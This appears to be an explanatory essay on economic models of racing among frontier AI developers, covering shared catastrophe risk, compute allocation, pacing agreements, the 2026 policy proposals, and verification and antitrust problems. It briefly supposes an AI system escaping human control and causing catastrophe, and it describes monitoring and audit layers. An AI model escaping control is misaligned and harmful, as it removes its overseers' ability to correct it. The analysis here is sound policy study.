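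The immediate effect on construction plans was small. Linford reports that Duke Energy kept its $103 billion investment plan, which relies heavily on gas, and that the Texas utility Oncor planned to raise its capital spending by 20%. OpenAI promised to listen to communities, which may affect where it builds more than how much it builds.

A national moratorium would be harder to avoid, but it wouldn't end the race. Developers could build abroad, install better chips at the sites they already had, or move chips from customers to research. A moratorium would also make existing data centers more valuable. A company that had built early would keep its advantage, so the threat of a moratorium could encourage developers to build sooner.

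### A danger that rivals share

Developers may also be risking harm far greater than local air pollution. If an AI system escaped human control and caused a catastrophe, it could harm the public and put every developer out of business. Economists can treat this risk as an externality, because a developer that speeds up gets the benefit of finishing early but bears only part of the added risk.

Suppose that three developers each expect to be worth $300 billion. One of them can finish a month early, but doing so adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster that ruins all three. The added risk costs each developer $3 billion on average, or $9 billion in total. If finishing early earns that developer $5 billion, it will hurry because the gain exceeds its own $3 billion expected loss, even though the three together lose at least $4 billion. It also leaves harm to people outside the industry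 out of its calculation.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) combines this problem with a contest for customers. Its model starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Developers divide their compute among research that makes AI more capable, safety research and serving customers. Going slowly gives safety research more time to make later AI systems less dangerous, but it also prolongs exposure to systems that are already risky.

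| Arrangement | Compute used for capability research | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Finishing early brings no advantage over rivals | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| A common rule may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| A common rule chooses the best pace for the industry | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

To see why developers race, consider how much a month's delay must reduce the danger before a developer accepts it. Gan measures this as a fall in cumulative hazard, which is roughly the probability of catastrophe when that probability is small. For the industry as a whole, a reduction of 0.25% is enough to make up for receiving its income a month later. For one of three rivals, the figure is

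3 × 0.25% + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25%

The first term is three times the industry's figure because each developer counts only a third of the danger it adds. In the second term, which comes from the contest, 0.075 is how much a month's lead improves a developer's odds of winning, 2 is the number of rivals, and 0.5 is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner. The contest therefore accounts for 7.5 of the 8.25 points.

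These inputs are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing developers put half their compute into capability research, then chose a contest strong enough to produce that behavior. The contest's large share therefore follows partly from this assumption.

The result also depends on the order in which we remove the two causes of risk, the contest and the shared danger. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If we first make each developer count all the danger it adds, removing the contest closes only 39% of the gap. The average is 65%. With a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the average falls to 44%, and the shared danger becomes the larger cause.

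One developer can't achieve much alone. When one of the three cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two slow down only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is about 27% of the reduction the rule would bring if it applied to all three.

Gan finds that the race would also slow if every developer immediately published its discoveries. No developer could then get ahead by working faster, and each would be fully exposed to the danger its research increased. In practice, publication is slower and less complete, and it would also help foreign rivals.

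However, a slower race doesn't necessarily use less compute. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months whatever the developers decide, so it grows eightfold during the 18-month race and almost 2,900-fold during the 69 months of the common rule. Under the rule, nearly all of that compute serves customers. No real industry would keep buying chips that fast without enough demand, but the example shows that data centers can keep growing even when research is limited.

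### When rivals would hold back

In January 2026, Hassabis was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and he answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) use this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* to introduce a model of two firms that advance until they decide to stop for good.

In this model, only further development creates danger, so firms can safely keep using what they have already built. Past a certain point, the danger of continuing outweighs the extra profit, even for a firm whose rival has already stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by that point, because either can stop there knowing that its rival will see this and do the same.

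The arrangement can fail if a firm is slow to notice that its rival has stopped. The firm that stops first loses customers until the other notices, and the danger continues to grow. If detection takes too long, both firms may race until disaster occurs. With faster detection they eventually stop, and on average they pass the safe stopping point by an amount at most roughly proportional to the delay.

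Whether firms stop also depends on trust. Suppose each firm fears that its rival will never stop. If they trust each other very little, both race to disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, faster monitoring can make things worse, because each firm prefers to keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, a firm believes there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. The firms can still agree to stop together if detection takes more than about 2.3 periods on average, but not if it takes between 0.6 and 2.3. If it takes less than 0.6 periods, stopping first becomes worthwhile. So little trust is enough in this example because the risk of disaster is very high.

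Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, allow firms to slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a steady rate, g, while a racing firm advances at a rate of 1. Danger arises only when the leading firm gets ahead of safety, and it continues until safety catches up. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. Two values of the risk separate the possible outcomes:

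lower limit = (1 − g)(α − β)

upper limit = (1 − g)α

Below the lower limit, the firms can't sustain an agreement to keep pace with safety, because both would earn more by racing. Between the limits, either outcome can last, because each firm will hold back if it expects the other to, and will race if it expects the other to race. Above the upper limit, the firms can't sustain permanent racing, because a leader would gain by slowing for a while even if its rival did not.

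If α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. If faster safety research raises g to 0.9, the limits fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and firms can cooperate at much lower levels of risk. A government could therefore make restraint easier by paying for safety research. But racing remains possible at low risk no matter how close g gets to 1.

Secrecy weakens cooperation here too. If a developer can hide its models for six months and g is 0.5, it can build a lead worth three months of racing before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside companies could shorten the time before rivals respond.

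These models' results differ partly because their assumptions about the danger differ. In *Racing to Ruin*, stopping ends the danger, while in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a firm that stops when it is too far ahead of safety remains in danger. Gan's model includes both kinds of danger, but each developer chooses a single research share for the whole period, so none can promise to slow down if the others do. This rules out the conditional cooperation that Hassabis and Amodei described.

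### The proposals of 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter on pacing. According to Fudenberg and Koh, it urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that pacing would need. Although tools alone don't set a pace, they seem a sensible place to start, because in the models developers are more likely to hold back if they can check on one another.

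Amodei's November proposals go further. He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside laboratories and government power to block risky training. He also suggests that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

If developers would otherwise start using a much stronger model every six months, this wait would lengthen each cycle by a third to a half. Gan's 18-month race would then take 24 to 27 months, far less than the 69 months under the common rule. This is only a rough comparison, since developers could continue other research while they waited. They could also use the chips to serve customers, so the wait might not save any electricity.

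Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. Amodei had already complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move far more slowly than AI.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the most prominent agreement so far. Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it with President Trump on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control: monitoring of models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

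The Accord is voluntary and sets no limit on speed. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding" and his adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei called it only "a start".

Gan's model estimates that, without a speed limit, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54% if every developer put 25% of its compute into safety instead of 5%. Developers would respond to the lower danger by raising capability research from 50% of their compute to 75%. With a common speed limit as well, the chance would be about 4%. Audits could also help rivals trust one another, but the Accord doesn't require companies to publish the results.

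In June, the US government used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Fable and Mythos models from public access, according to the Center for American Progress. Anthropic restored them on July 1. Blocking public access to a model reduces the reward for finishing first, but it doesn't prevent the developer from using the model privately to build the next one.

Developers that agree on a pace among themselves may also break competition law. In September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

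Courts have good reason to suspect such agreements. In the simple contest, five developers that cut their spending by 90% would save $216 billion in total, even if no one was safer as a result. Gan notes that Justice Department guidance allows for weighing the benefits of some joint research and safety standards against the harm to competition. He argues for separating standards on the pace of research from agreements on prices or output, but his model has no prices, so he can't use it to show that customers would be unharmed. A limit set by law would avoid much of the problem, because the developers wouldn't be choosing it themselves.

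### Objections to a limit

Foreign developers could carry on. If Chinese developers stayed seven months behind the original 18-month path, they would finish in 25 months, while American developers under Gan's rule would take 69. But Chinese developers have so far followed advances made elsewhere, so a slower leader might slow them too, though nobody knows by how much. Fudenberg and Koh think their models may apply to rivalry between the United States and China. If so, a lasting agreement would depend on each country being able to detect cheating.

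Verification is difficult even within one country. Inspectors can find a gigawatt data center from its power lines and cooling equipment, but they can't tell from outside whether its chips are serving customers or training a new model. Gan's rule limits the share of compute used for research, so enforcing it would require someone to see what the chips were doing. That access could expose trade secrets, and a foreign government might refuse it for fear of spying.

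Delay would also postpone AI's benefits. If AI that surpassed human scientists would add just 1% to the output of a $30 trillion economy, a 51-month delay would lose about $1.3 trillion of output. Medical discoveries might also come too late for some patients. Gan's comparison leaves out these losses to customers and the harm a catastrophe would do outside the industry. The case for a long delay therefore depends heavily on the danger, and someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is far below 25% should want a much shorter delay.

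Fudenberg and Koh note that critics such as the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz warn that government limits could mainly protect the leading companies. A rule that slowed everyone equally would preserve the current ranking. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, however, the leader slows down while the follower races to catch up, and then the two keep the same pace. A fairer limit might therefore let smaller developers go faster, but that would make it less attractive to the leaders whose support it needs.

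Developers could respond to a limit on compute by improving their methods. If algorithmic efficiency rose sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a developer under a fixed limit would have 36 times as much effective compute after two years. At the 1.5-fold rate that Gundlach's results suggest for small-scale research, it would have 2.25 times as much. At either rate, governments would have to keep lowering the limit to hold capability steady. The work they needed to monitor would also shift from large buildings to code that a few researchers could keep secret. Carbon prices and electricity charges would also encourage developers to improve efficiency, so measures that reduced the pollution from AI could make its pace harder to control.
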